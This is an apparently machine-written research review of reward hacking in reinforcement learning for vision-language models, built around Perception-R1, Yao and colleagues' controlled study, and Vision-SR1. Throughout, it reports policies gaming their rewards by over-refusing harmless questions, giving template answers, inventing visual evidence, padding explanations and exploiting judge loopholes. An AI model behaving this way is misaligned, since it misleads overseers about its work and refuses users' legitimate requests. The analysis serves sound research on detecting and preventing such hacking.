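The full method beat plain GRPO by 2.4 points, but the repetition penalty alone accounted for 1.1 of them. The remaining 1.4 points (after rounding) are the fairest estimate of what the labels add. The method also beat plain GRPO by 2.1 points when Xiao and colleagues trained on 16,800 problems, mostly about charts and icons, with labels from a different VLM.

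As the blank-image runs showed, higher benchmark scores can come from better calculation or formatting. Xiao and colleagues therefore had three annotators check responses to 50 MathVista problems for errors in reading the diagram. Before training, the model read the diagram correctly in 22 cases and answered correctly in 30. After GRPO with a reward for answers and format, it read the diagram correctly in 24 and answered correctly in 38. In 15 of those 38, it had misread something that mattered for the solution.

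Perception-R1 corrected the untrained model's reading in 10 cases and introduced errors in 2. A McNemar test, which uses only the cases where two models differ, gives p = 0.04. For plain GRPO, the counts were 4 and 2, with p = 0.69. These tests support an improvement by Perception-R1 over the untrained model, but they are weaker evidence that the labels caused it, because neither test compares the two trained models with each other.

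### Weak judges and direct scoring

The clearest sign of reward hacking came when Xiao and colleagues kept the same labels but used smaller judges. The trained model performed worse as the judge got smaller. With a judge of 7 billion parameters, the visual reward rose quickly and levelled off early, but the trained model scored below the untrained one on MathVerse (46.1% against 47.4%) and on MathVision, a set of competition problems (24.2% against 25.1%). Because the labels had not changed, the worse results were due to the judge.

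In another run, Perception-R1 dropped the labels and had a larger VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, rate how well each response matched the image. The policy pushed this rating close to its maximum within about 100 steps. From then on, its reward for correct answers was lower than that of the policy trained with labels. Its benchmark average was 51.0, slightly above plain GRPO but below GRPO with the repetition penalty.

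Both scorers seem to have failed early. If drift were the cause, we would expect a scorer to be reliable at first and become less so as the responses changed. A rapid rise is more consistent with a flaw that the policy could exploit from the start, but only human checks of the scores at several stages of training could settle this.

Xiao and colleagues also tested random errors by flipping a share of the judge's verdicts. The average fell from 53.0 to 51.9 with 10% flipped and to 51.5 with 20%. They regard the method as robust because both figures beat plain GRPO. But GRPO with the repetition penalty reaches 51.7, so the errors erase almost all of the labels' benefit. Random errors are also easier to tolerate than consistent ones, because they partly average out over many rollouts, whereas a policy can learn to produce whatever a judge regularly overrates.

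### The drift argument

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition*, give drift as one reason to replace external labels with the self-generated reward of their method, Vision-SR1. The argument has five steps:

1. Developers prepare the labels or the scorer before reinforcement learning begins, with the outputs of that time in mind.
2. Reinforcement learning changes what the policy writes.
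3. The reward is less accurate on the new outputs than on the old ones.
4. Training favours outputs that the reward overrates, so the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.
5. The reward should therefore change along with the policy.

The second step is safe to assume, because any successful training changes the policy's outputs. The third and fourth are empirical claims, which Li and colleagues support by citing an earlier experiment on language models. Their own comparison with Perception-R1 can't test drift, because they compared finished models that had trained on different data.

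### The over-optimization law

They cite an experiment from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied training against a fixed reward model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. Collecting enough human comparisons would have cost too much, so Gao et al. used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. They used this model to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they trained a language model against one of the smaller models while tracking the true reward.

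The true reward first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed

R(d) = d (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting policy, log is the natural logarithm, and R is zero at the start. The constant b determines how quickly the gains shrink as the policy moves away. For illustration, take a = 1 and b = 0.3:

| Distance d | True reward R |
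|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.59 |
| 10.3 | 3.09 |
| 20 | 2.03 |
| 28 | 0.00 |

The slope of R is a − b − b log d. It reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1 = 2.33, so the peak is at d ≈ 10.3. R returns to zero when log d = a/b = 3.33, at d ≈ 28. A policy that has moved this far is no better than it was before training, even though its score from the fixed reward model may be higher than ever. The second distance is e (about 2.72) times the first for any values of a and b.

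In the experiments, b was smaller for larger reward models, and more comparison data also reduced the damage. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the true reward the policy reached at a given distance.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra text has stopped helping. This is drift in the sense of steps 3 and 4, so the argument has experimental support for reward models of this sort. But all of the experiments used text, without images or a fixed list of facts, and the true reward was itself the output of a model.

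### Later measurements of the law

*Direct alignment* methods train on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes these methods' results, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the true reward. Over-optimization therefore doesn't require a separate reward model. The exact formula is less certain, because a quadratic curve in d fit about as well.

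Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of preference data can take a policy. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If pM is 1,000, the data limit the gain to 3.9σ. If pM is 1,000,000, the limit is 5.4σ, so a thousand times as much data raises it by only 38%. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), allowing the policy to move further no longer raises the limit.

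The predicted pattern closely fitted the results of tests that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards and up to 300,000 comparisons. The tests again used text, and selected or reweighted responses instead of training a policy by reinforcement learning. The theory also assumes that developers choose the comparisons in advance, so it gives a limit for fixed data but does not show how much new comparisons would help.

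### Labels that no longer cover the responses

Perception-R1 bases its reward on a list of visual facts and a general-purpose judge, rather than on a reward model trained on old outputs. The list and the judge can fail in different ways. The facts stay true as the model changes, but the list covers only those used in one Gemini solution.

Suppose the diagram in the chord problem also gave the length of the other chord, AC, as 48. The problem states that the two chords are equally far from the centre, so they have the same length, and half of 48 is 24. A policy that solved the problem this way would have used the image correctly, but it might state neither of the two labels, and its visual reward would then be zero. This may happen more often as the policy develops its own methods. The error is relatively safe because it underrates a good response. It pushes the policy towards Gemini's method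 and wastes some learning, but it doesn't reward inventing facts.

Accurate labels can also stop being useful. If every rollout for a problem includes every fact on the list, they all get the same visual reward, so it has no effect on the advantages. Perception-R1 trains on the same 1,442 problems 25 times, so this may happen with some lists.

The natural remedy is to supply new problems. *VICO* (2026) uses a second model to edit visual problems so that the policy solves about half of them, and a program computes the correct answer from the data behind the edited scene. The problems get harder as the policy improves, but the policy has no influence on which answer counts as correct.

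### A judge facing new kinds of response

A judge that works well on ordinary solutions may be less accurate on long lists of possible facts or on responses that contradict themselves. Training encourages such responses if they earn more reward. The repetition that Xiao and colleagues had to penalise was a mild case of this. Perception-R1 also trains without a KL penalty, so no explicit term in the reward or objective keeps the policy close to its initial responses.

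Fixed judges can fail in robotics, where developers use VLMs to decide whether a robot has completed its task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, with a fixed VLM as the only source of reward. The reward rose during training, but the robot did not complete the task in any of five runs. The VLM often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut.

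This is clear evidence of reward hacking, but not of drift. The VLM misjudged a stage of the task that any robot must pass through, so the error didn't depend on unfamiliar behaviour. The remedy that Gumbsch and colleagues propose also keeps the judge and its instructions fixed during training. Before training, a second VLM rewrites the instructions and tests them on 3 to 10 demonstrations, with a score that mainly penalises false reports of success. Across a range of simulated tasks, robots learned better with these rewards than with those from other VLM judges. In this case, making the fixed judge more accurate was enough for a large improvement.

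A revised judge isn't necessarily better on every kind of output. *JET* (2026) compared a judge whose program had evolved with one that used a fixed rubric, on the same records of software agents' work. The evolved judge's error was 23–25% smaller on partly completed tasks, but the fixed judge was more accurate on complete failures. Overrating failures is dangerous in reinforcement learning, so the evolved judge might not be safer to train against even if its average error is lower.

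### Reward models trained on old outputs

The over-optimization law applies most directly to reward models trained on examples of earlier outputs. An early example for VLMs is LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun and colleagues described in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023). People compared pairs of responses and marked the one with more hallucinations, and a reward model learned from their choices. To guard against reward hacking, Sun and colleagues also gave the reward model image captions and other fixed, known facts when it scored a response.

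PERCEVAL, a more recent reward model, marks errors within a response instead of scoring the whole. Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, sampled responses from Qwen2.5-VL before reinforcement learning and had Gemini-2.5-Pro check them against the images. PERCEVAL learned from these checks to compare each claim in a response with the image and to copy out the false ones. During training, the advantage of token t in rollout i becomes

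A'_{i,t} = A_i − α m_{i,t} |A_i|

where m_{i,t} is 1 if the token belongs to a false claim and 0 otherwise, and α is between 0 and 1. In the fruit-bowl example, the lucky guess had an advantage of +1.22. With α = 0.5, the tokens of its invented remark about the bananas would get +0.61. In a response with a wrong answer, the advantage of a false claim would go from −0.82 to −1.23. Because α cannot exceed 1, a hallucination in a response with a positive advantage never gets a negative one. At worst, the update ignores it.

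Min and colleagues report that, for a 3-billion-parameter policy, average gains over plain GRPO are about 4% on visual search, 3% on mathematics and charts, and 1% on other perception tasks. One of the largest gains, from 86.95% to 90.43%, is on a benchmark subset of only 191 images, so it amounts to a few more correct answers.

PERCEVAL is worth checking for drift because it was trained on the kind of output that training then changed. The gains show that any loss of accuracy did not cancel its benefit, but it may still have become less accurate. A policy could avoid its penalties by making fewer or vaguer claims about the image, and benchmark scores might not reveal this. Having people check PERCEVAL's verdicts on responses from the beginning and end of training would be a more direct test.

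### Refreshing the scorer

If a reward model becomes less accurate on new outputs, developers can collect fresh comparisons and train a new one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used their law to estimate the benefit. Suppose the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Adding up the gains from k rounds of length d/k gives

R = d (a − b log d + b log k)

With a = 1 and b = 0.3, four rounds would raise the true reward at d = 10.3 from 3.1 to 7.4. This prediction assumes that a and b are the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must fail for very large k, because the predicted reward grows without limit as k increases.

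A comparison on real robots gave a similar result. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes RLER, a method by Wu and colleagues that refits a reward model on the robot's own attempts between rounds of training. After two rounds, success had risen from 64% to 84% on one task and from 60% to 86% on another, which was 8 to 12 points better than with the same reward model kept fixed. Training with the fixed model still raised success by at least 8 points on each task.

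As of October 2026, no published VLM experiment appears to compare fixed with refreshed visual labels, or a fixed with a refreshed judge, while keeping the policy, images and questions the same. The claim that drift makes external visual labels prone to hacking therefore rests on results from text and robotics.

### When the reward moves with the policy

Even if drift is real, it is not enough reason to have the policy produce its own reward. In the calculation by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, people compare the policy's latest outputs, and the new reward model is trained on those comparisons, so the standard for judging the outputs still comes from outside the policy. A self-generated reward also keeps up with the latest outputs, but without that outside standard.

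Wang and colleagues warn that the reward may then share the policy's errors. If the policy misreads GE as 12 and the same model checks the description, it may well accept the mistake. That description would earn no credit against the fixed label "GE = 10", however much the policy had changed.

A reward that changes during training can also make the training harder to control and interpret. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains language models for chemistry, keeps its judge frozen for this reason. If the judge changed too, it would be harder to tell which parts of a response had earned the reward, and the researchers could not attribute an improvement to the policy alone. These are reasons for the design choice rather than experimental findings.

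*J-Zero* (2026) suggests that a judge can change with the policy without getting worse. Its judge adapts alongside a language model that learns from tasks written by another model. As the judge adapted, its accuracy on RM-Bench, an outside set of preference comparisons, rose from 92.61% to 93.95%, with most of the gain coming from difficult comparisons. So shared errors are a risk but not inevitable, at least in text. But RM-Bench contains no images, and a judge could improve on it while still accepting the policy's misreadings of diagrams.

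## A controlled study of reward hacking with cheap automatic rewards

Reward hacking was an unwanted result of using small judges in the Perception-R1 experiments, but Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provoked it on purpose in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same models with rewards of different quality and had a much larger VLM grade the responses. Most of the rewards are simple programs that look for phrases and count words, so their formulas show which bad responses will score well.

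### Questions to answer or refuse

In the main task, the model should answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The questions come from four public safety benchmarks. Qwen3.5-397B, a large model from the same developer as the policy, labelled the risk of each question and wrote a reference response to it.

Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 2,439 examples, nearly 90% of them harmless, so that the model would normally answer. They then trained each model with GRPO on 649 questions, of which 234 (36%) were risky, and tested it on 320 other questions.

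The simplest reward checks whether a response contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot" and gives these scores:

| Question | Response refuses | Response answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The reward also subtracts 0.01 per word, adds 0.1 for responses longer than five words, and penalises heavy repetition. We call it form-only because it ignores the image and the content of the answer, although it uses the risk label.

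On clearly harmless or risky questions, the form-only reward favours the right decision, but when the policy is unsure, it can favour refusing a question that is probably harmless. Refusing a question that is risky with probability p earns 3p − 1.5(1 − p) = 4.5p − 1.5 on average, and answering it earns the negative of that, so refusing is better whenever p is above 1/3. If an answer would be 100 words longer than a refusal, the length penalty lowers this threshold to 2/9. Since 36% of the training questions are risky, a policy that could not tell risky questions from harmless ones would do best by refusing everything.

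The length penalty also discourages useful answers. A careful 150-word answer to a harmless question earns 1.5 − 1.5 + 0.1 = 0.1, while a six-word answer earns 1.54 even if it is wrong.

The keyword reward gives less weight to the decision to refuse, no longer favours refusal on ambiguous questions, and adds

k = 3√c

where c is the share of the reference response's distinct words that appear in the policy's response. Refusing a harmless question now costs more, because a refusal has few words in common with a normal answer.

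The evidence reward adds a check against a list of things visible in the image, about 19 per image, which Qwen3.5-397B also prepared. The two new terms are

0.5 × 1.5√v − 0.8 × 2u

where v is the share of the list that the response mentions and u is the share of the response's content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference.

### Right answers with invented evidence

Yao and colleagues describe three forms of reward hacking. In over-refusal, the policy declines harmless questions. In template answers, it gives nearly the same high-scoring text whatever the question. In the third, it invents visual evidence, though the final answer may still be correct.

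An invented chart has three blue bars showing sales of 40 in 2021, 55 in 2022 and 48 in 2023. The question is which year had the highest sales, and the reference is "The 2022 bar is the tallest, at 55." The last column gives the value of k.

| Response | Visual evidence | Reference words covered | Keyword score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The 2022 bar is the tallest, at 55." | correct | 7 of 7 | 3.00 |
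| "The red 2022 bar is the tallest, at 70, just above the dotted average line." | invented | 6 of 7 | 2.78 |
| "2022" | none | 1 of 7 | 1.13 |

All three answers are right. The keyword formula gives the answer with the invented colour, value and line almost the same score as the one with the correct reading, and a far higher score than the plain answer.

Earlier work found the same problem in trained models. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) studied VLMs trained with reinforcement learning to include visual cues in their reasoning. The cues were often wrong even when the answer was right, and corrupting them hardly changed the answers. The paper attributes this to rewards that encouraged visual cues without checking whether they were correct. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) also found that correct answers were only weakly associated with reasoning that was faithful to the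 image.

### Four measures

The grader, Qwen3-VL-235B, receives the image, the question, the risk label and the reference response. The hacking rate is the share of the trained model's responses that it labels as hacking:

RHR = P(hacking)

Its instructions list needless refusals, short templates, generic or irrelevant answers, unhelpful caution, and output that looks safe at the expense of correctness. The list omits invented evidence, so this rate may miss responses like the second one in the chart example.

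The newly rewarded failure rate covers only the questions on which the trained model's response earns more reward than the starting model's:

NRFR = P(hacking | r_trained > r_start)

Suppose the grader finds hacking in 40 of 100 responses, and the reward rose on 50 of the questions. If the failures were left over from the starting model and unrelated to the reward, we would expect about 20 of them among those 50 questions. If there are 30, the newly rewarded failure rate is 60%, well above the overall 40%. The reward gains are then concentrated on bad responses, which suggests that training encouraged them. Yao and colleagues report this pattern for the 2B and 32B models under both the form-only and the keyword reward.

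This measure only partly separates new failures from inherited ones, because it does not require the starting model's response to have been sound. If the starting model refused a harmless question in 30 words and the trained model refuses it in 10, the shorter refusal earns 0.2 more reward and counts as a newly rewarded failure. A more direct measure would count the questions where the starting model gave a sound response and the trained model gave a reward-hacking one.

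The remaining two measures compare the responses directly. The grader scores both from 0 to 10, which gives the mean quality change

ROG = (1/N) × Σ (s_trained − s_start)

and the share of responses that became worse

WR = P(s_trained < s_start)

### The effects of reward and model size

The hacking rate fell with a better reward and with a larger model, but it never reached zero:

| Parameters | Form-only reward | Keyword reward | Evidence reward |
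|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Under the form-only reward, average quality fell by 0.98 points for the 2B model and 0.64 points for the 32B model. At 32B, 54.9% of responses got worse, but only 18.3% counted as hacking. A response counted as worse if the grader's score dropped at all, so a correct but shorter and less specific answer could lose a point without being hacking. The length penalty encourages such answers.

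Average quality rose at every model size under the keyword reward, by 0.01 to 0.48 points. But 26.4% of the 32B model's responses got worse, as did 35–42% of the smaller models' responses. Training may not have caused all of these declines, because two equally good sets of responses would also differ in quality from question to question.

The comparison may make the keyword reward look better than it is, because this reward trains the policy to write like references from a Qwen model, and the grader is another Qwen model that is given similar references.

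Hacking does not always decline as models become more capable. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found that reasoning models trained with RLVR took more shortcuts on complex tasks and when they used more computation per answer. Yao and colleagues varied the number of parameters but not the computation per answer.

### Ambiguous questions

Adding ambiguous questions to both training and testing raised the 2B model's hacking rate from 42.6% to 48.1% under the form-only reward, from 25.5% to 30.6% under the keyword reward, and from 27.7% to 36.7% under the evidence reward. The 32B model's rate under the keyword reward rose from 11.9% to 15.8%.

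The ambiguous questions made up 182 of the 512 test questions, so the hacking rates on them must be higher than these totals. If the 2B model's rates on the other questions stayed the same, its rates on the ambiguous questions were about 58% under the form-only reward and 40% under the keyword reward.

Yao and colleagues attribute the increase in hacking to the rewards, not to the difficulty of the questions. This is convincing for the form-only reward, which gives a refusal 1.5 points more than an answer on every ambiguous question, even though the reference responses are answers with a short safety note. But hacking also increased with the keyword reward, which favours answering these questions, so difficulty probably has some effect too.

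### Checking visual evidence by keyword or by judge

The evidence check was meant to improve the keyword reward, but it raised the hacking rate at every model size, by 2.2 to 3.4 points. This may be because the formula adds 0.38 to the reward for mentioning 5 of 19 listed objects, whatever the response says about them. If the list contains "knife", "chair" and "table", a response can put the knife on the wrong piece of furniture without losing any reward. The formula also penalises a correct mention of a "couch" if the list and reference say "sofa".

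However, the increase is small. At 2B it is about seven responses out of 320, which could easily be chance in a single comparison. Seeing an increase at all four model sizes makes a real effect more likely, but the four comparisons are not fully independent because they share the same questions, evidence lists and grader.

On chart questions, Yao and colleagues replaced the word lists with a VLM judge that looked at the image and rated each response as grounded, partly grounded or not grounded. This lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only when the check is reliable.

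Two features of the design weaken this conclusion. The task changed along with the check, so evidence rewards may work better on charts than on safety questions. Qwen3-VL-235B was also both the judge during training and the grader of the final responses, so training against it could lower the measured rate without making the responses more faithful. Running both checks on the same questions with a different grader would be a fairer test.

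A text-only experiment supports the conclusion and avoids the second problem. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked an action. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so they could calculate exactly which reasons mattered and score the true quality of each explanation.

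One reward in the study checked only whether the cited reasons were enough to determine the decision. It rose to 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667, because the policy had learned to pad its explanations. In one case it cited eight reasons when three were enough. Padding also hacked a reward for covering the true reasons, which had no penalty for extra ones. Using an LLM judge as the reward did no harm compared with training on the exact score. The evidence reward has a similar weakness to the hacked rewards because it does not penalise listing objects irrelevant to the question.

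### Judges have loopholes too

A judge that can interpret sentences is less likely to reward a list of words, but a policy can still exploit it. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two large VLMs, describes pilot runs in which the policy learned to answer counting questions with "a correct number between 0 and 10", which some LLM-based reward models accepted.

*Vero* (2026) describes a VLM that invented evidence when an LLM judge scored its responses. When describing screenshots, the model claimed a "15px vertical gap between username and password fields" and gave exact colour codes, details that nobody could reliably determine from the image. It also praised its own thoroughness. Stricter instructions, including the lowest score for any response that evaluated itself, reportedly solved the problem. The rule against self-evaluation removes the self-praise, but it cannot by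 itself detect a false measurement.

Not every flaw in a judge leads to hacking. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems with LLM judges, some of which accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer. For each bad response, they multiplied how often the starting policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs with hacking, the policy first exploited the response with the highest product.

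Lyu and colleagues had to add such responses to the fine-tuning data because the unmodified policy almost never produced them, so their result does not show how often hacking arises naturally. It does suggest that developers should test a judge on the policy's own responses as well as on standard examples.

### GRPO, RLOO and DAPO

Yao and colleagues also compared three training algorithms, using a reward they built to be exploited. It gives +5 for one exact refusal sentence, +1 for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a penalty for long responses. It ignores the image, the question and the risk label, so the only way to maximise it is to refuse everything.

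RLOO, or REINFORCE leave-one-out, compares each reward with the average of the other rewards in its group but does not divide by the standard deviation. DAPO is the variant of GRPO that Gao and colleagues used in their tests without images. Hacking rates across model sizes were 48–53% for GRPO and 67–68% for RLOO. For DAPO, the rate fell from 67.2% at 2B to 48.5% at 4B and 45.5% at 8B.

Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO resists hacking because it normalises extreme rewards. If one of eight rollouts earns a reward of +5 and the rest earn −1, the +5 rollout has an advantage of 6 under RLOO and √7 ≈ 2.65 under GRPO. Raising its reward to +50 would raise the RLOO advantage to 51 and leave the GRPO advantage unchanged. However, their RLOO runs also included the KL penalty in the reward, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of normalisation.

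Normalisation can also make hacking easier. If only one response in a group of eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of 2.65, even if its reward is only slightly higher than the others. If six of the eight succeed, each gets only 0.58. Lyu and colleagues observed hacking only on hard problems, where a successful trick is often the only response in its group to earn the reward, and so gets the larger advantage.

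When a reward favours only refusal, an algorithm can also look robust because it learns slowly, and GRPO was the slowest to raise the reward at the 2B size. The ranking of algorithms may not apply to rewards that honest answers can also earn. Under the more ordinary rewards in *Vero*, GRPO and DAPO gave the same average benchmark score, 54.3, although that comparison did not measure hacking.

### Limits of the grader and of the rewards

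Qwen models served as the policy and the final grader and supplied the risk labels, references and evidence lists, so errors they share could go unnoticed. The grading prompt for paired comparisons also identified which response came from the trained model, and this could bias the quality scores in either direction. Ratings by people who did not know the source of each response would address both problems, at least on a sample.

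A grader from another model family would be a cheaper check. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used one in mathematics, comparing the training reward with GPT-4o's verdicts on 1,000 questions at each checkpoint. The comparison showed that a verifier that did well in static tests became unreliable during training.

The choice of policy may also matter. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, in coding experiments, Qwen models learned to hack slowly and GPT-OSS models generalised hacking across problems much more readily. If this also holds for image tasks, other VLMs could hack more than the ones Yao and colleagues used.

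The form-only reward is deliberately worse than what a careful developer would use, so its hacking rate of 42.6% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary training. Comparing the rewards is more informative because it shows how changing one part of the reward affects the results. But the runs were small, with 649 training questions and responses of at most 256 tokens, and longer training can expose further flaws. In the GLM pilot runs, the policy began to give its evasive counting answers only after more than 500 iterations.

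Large training runs combine many tasks, and a weak reward for one task can hurt performance on others. In another GLM experiment, the reward for science and mathematics was carefully tuned, but the reward for questions about several images was not. The policy learned to exploit the weaker reward, and after step 150 its scores on science and mathematics benchmarks also fell sharply.

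## Vision-SR1: rewarding descriptions that can replace the image

Perception-R1 rewards a response for stating facts that another model listed in advance. Vision-SR1, which Li and colleagues proposed in August 2025 and revised in April 2026, instead tests a description by using it in place of the image. The description earns a reward if the model can answer the question correctly from the description alone. The model being trained both writes the description and answers from it, so it needs no list of facts or other labels for the image. The training data must still contain the correct answer to every question so that the model's answer can be checked.

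### Two passes through one model

In the first pass, the model receives the image and the question. It is instructed to write a self-contained description detailed enough to lead to the correct answer, then write reasoning that may draw on both the description and the image, and finally answer in a single word or phrase.

In the second pass, the same model receives the question and the description, but not the image or its earlier reasoning. It reasons again and gives a second answer.

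In the chord problem from Geometry3K, the second pass can calculate the correct answer, 24, from a description that includes GE = 10 and GE ⊥ DF, so the description receives the visual reward. If the description gives GE as 12, the same calculation leads to about 23.1, and the description receives no visual reward.

This partly addresses the warning by Wang and colleagues that a model that scores itself may accept its own mistakes. Vision-SR1 checks the model's answer to the question against the known answer, rather than asking the model whether the description is true. A misreading that both passes share still loses the reward if it makes the answer wrong.

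### Two rewards, two advantages

Let a* be the known answer, a_i the first-pass answer of rollout i, and a′_i the answer from its description alone. The two rewards are

r_a,i = 1 if a_i = a*, and 0 otherwise

r_v,i = 1 if a′_i = a*, and 0 otherwise

There is also a reward for correct formatting, which the example below leaves out. Vision-SR1 does not add the rewards and normalise the total. It calculates a separate advantage for each, using the GRPO formula:

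A_a,i = (r_a,i − mean(r_a)) / std(r_a)

A_v,i = (r_v,i − mean(r_v)) / std(r_v)

Here is an invented group of four for the chord problem:

| Rollout | Answer reward | Visual reward | Answer advantage | Visual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Describes both facts and answers 24 | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1.73 |
| 2. Describes "a circle with two chords" and guesses 24 | 1 | 0 | +1 | −0.58 |
| 3. Misreads GE as 12 and answers 23.1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |
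| 4. Describes little and answers 13 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |

Half of the answers are correct, so the answer rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Only one description is sufficient, so the visual rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. The guesser gets +1 for its answer and −0.58 for its description. If only the answer had been rewarded, rollouts 1 and 2 would have received the same score.

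### Which tokens does the visual advantage update?

The separation would be most useful if the visual advantage applied only to the description tokens and the answer advantage only to the reasoning and the answer. Training would then discourage the empty description in rollout 2 while encouraging the answer that followed it. It is not clear that Vision-SR1 works this way.

Li and colleagues do not make clear which tokens each reward updates. In the abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, titled *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition and Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, they write that they compute advantages and log probabilities separately for the two rewards, then calculate the loss from the combined sum. Separate log probabilities suggest two sets of tokens, but a combined sum could mean that both advantages act on the whole response.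 In their conclusion, they claim a separate backpropagation pathway for each reward, which again suggests two sets. In the appendix, they remark that the self-reward implicitly rewards text-only reasoning, which could mean that the update also covers the text of the second pass, or only that better reasoning carries over.

The difference is large for a rollout that guesses the answer. If both advantages apply to the whole response, rollout 1 gets +2.73, rollout 2 gets +0.42, and the other two get −1.58. Training then makes the useless description in rollout 2 more likely along with the guess, though less strongly than a reward for answers alone would.

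If rollout 3 had described the diagram correctly and made its only mistake in the first calculation, it would have earned the visual reward but not the answer reward. The group's visual advantages would then be +1, −1, +1 and −1. If both advantages apply to the whole response, they cancel for rollouts 2 and 3, so the model learns nothing from rollout 2's lucky guess or from rollout 3's good description and bad calculation. Adding the two rewards before normalising would give the same zeros. In this group, calculating the advantages separately helps only if they also apply to separate tokens.

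### Sufficient is not the same as true

The visual reward depends on whether a description leads to the right answer, so it doesn't penalize errors that leave the answer unchanged. In the invented bar chart of annual sales, a description with a red 2022 bar at 70 would earn the full reward even though the bar was blue and stood at 55, because 2022 would still be the best year. Perception-R1 has a similar gap, since it doesn't check claims outside its list.

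When the wording of a question nearly determines the answer, the model will also guess correctly in the second pass, whatever the description contains. The visual reward is therefore least reliable on the same questions as the answer reward.

A description can also earn the reward by stating the answer, a failure known as answer leakage. The Vision-SR1 prompt calls for a description that can lead to the correct answer and has no rule against stating that answer.

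The reward can also be too low. A good description earns nothing if the model makes a mistake in the second pass, and some visual evidence is hard to put into words. *Seeing with You* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a related method called PRCO, gives layout, texture, fine spatial relations and geometric detail as examples. Descriptions of such images may earn little reward however carefully the model looked.

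The model that reads the description also changes during training. Suppose it gets better at calculation and goes from solving 40% of problems with sufficient descriptions to solving 70%. Its average visual reward would rise even if the descriptions stayed the same, so a rising visual reward is not evidence of better descriptions. Comparisons within a group are not distorted, because the same model reads every description in the group.

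### Training and results

Li and colleagues trained Xiaomi's MiMo-VL-7B and the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL for 200 steps. The Hugging Face page for a released Vision-SR1 model lists 9,000 examples for an initial supervised stage and 47,000 for reinforcement learning. The data come from 23 sources and are divided evenly among general visual understanding, science and visual mathematics.

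The most useful baseline is a model that Li and colleagues trained on the same 47,000 examples with rewards only for answers and format. They call it Vision-R1, after an earlier method. For the two Qwen models they also trained a version that writes descriptions but earns no visual reward. These are average scores on seven benchmarks:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Answer-only training | Descriptions without visual reward | Vision-SR1 |
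|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 47.6 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | – | 49.5 |

Vision-SR1 beat answer-only training by 1.7 points on the 3B model, 1.5 on the 7B model and 3.5 on MiMo. The gains over the untrained models are much larger but harder to interpret. The untrained 3B model scored 27.1 on HallusionBench, a set of yes/no questions designed to expose hallucinations, and 25.5 on MMMU, where most questions have four options. If these are plain accuracies, the HallusionBench score is far below chance and the MMMU score is at chance. Much of the improvement after training may therefore come from giving answers in a form that the scorer accepts.

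One passage in the paper overstates the method's advantage. Li and colleagues write that the 7B model scored 40.7 on MMMU-Pro and 52.2 on MMMU, while a baseline trained on the same data scored 34.9 and 42.8. In their table, these lower scores belong to the original Vision-R1 model, which was trained only on mathematical data. The baseline trained on the same data scored 39.8 and 51.8, so the margins are 0.9 and 0.4 points rather than 5.8 and 9.4.

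The gains are also uneven. Scores on VisNumBench, a test of visual number sense, rose by 11.1 points for MiMo and 5.2 for the 3B model, over 40% of each model's total gain. Only the 3B model on MathVision scored lower than with answer-only training, at 29.3 compared with 29.9.

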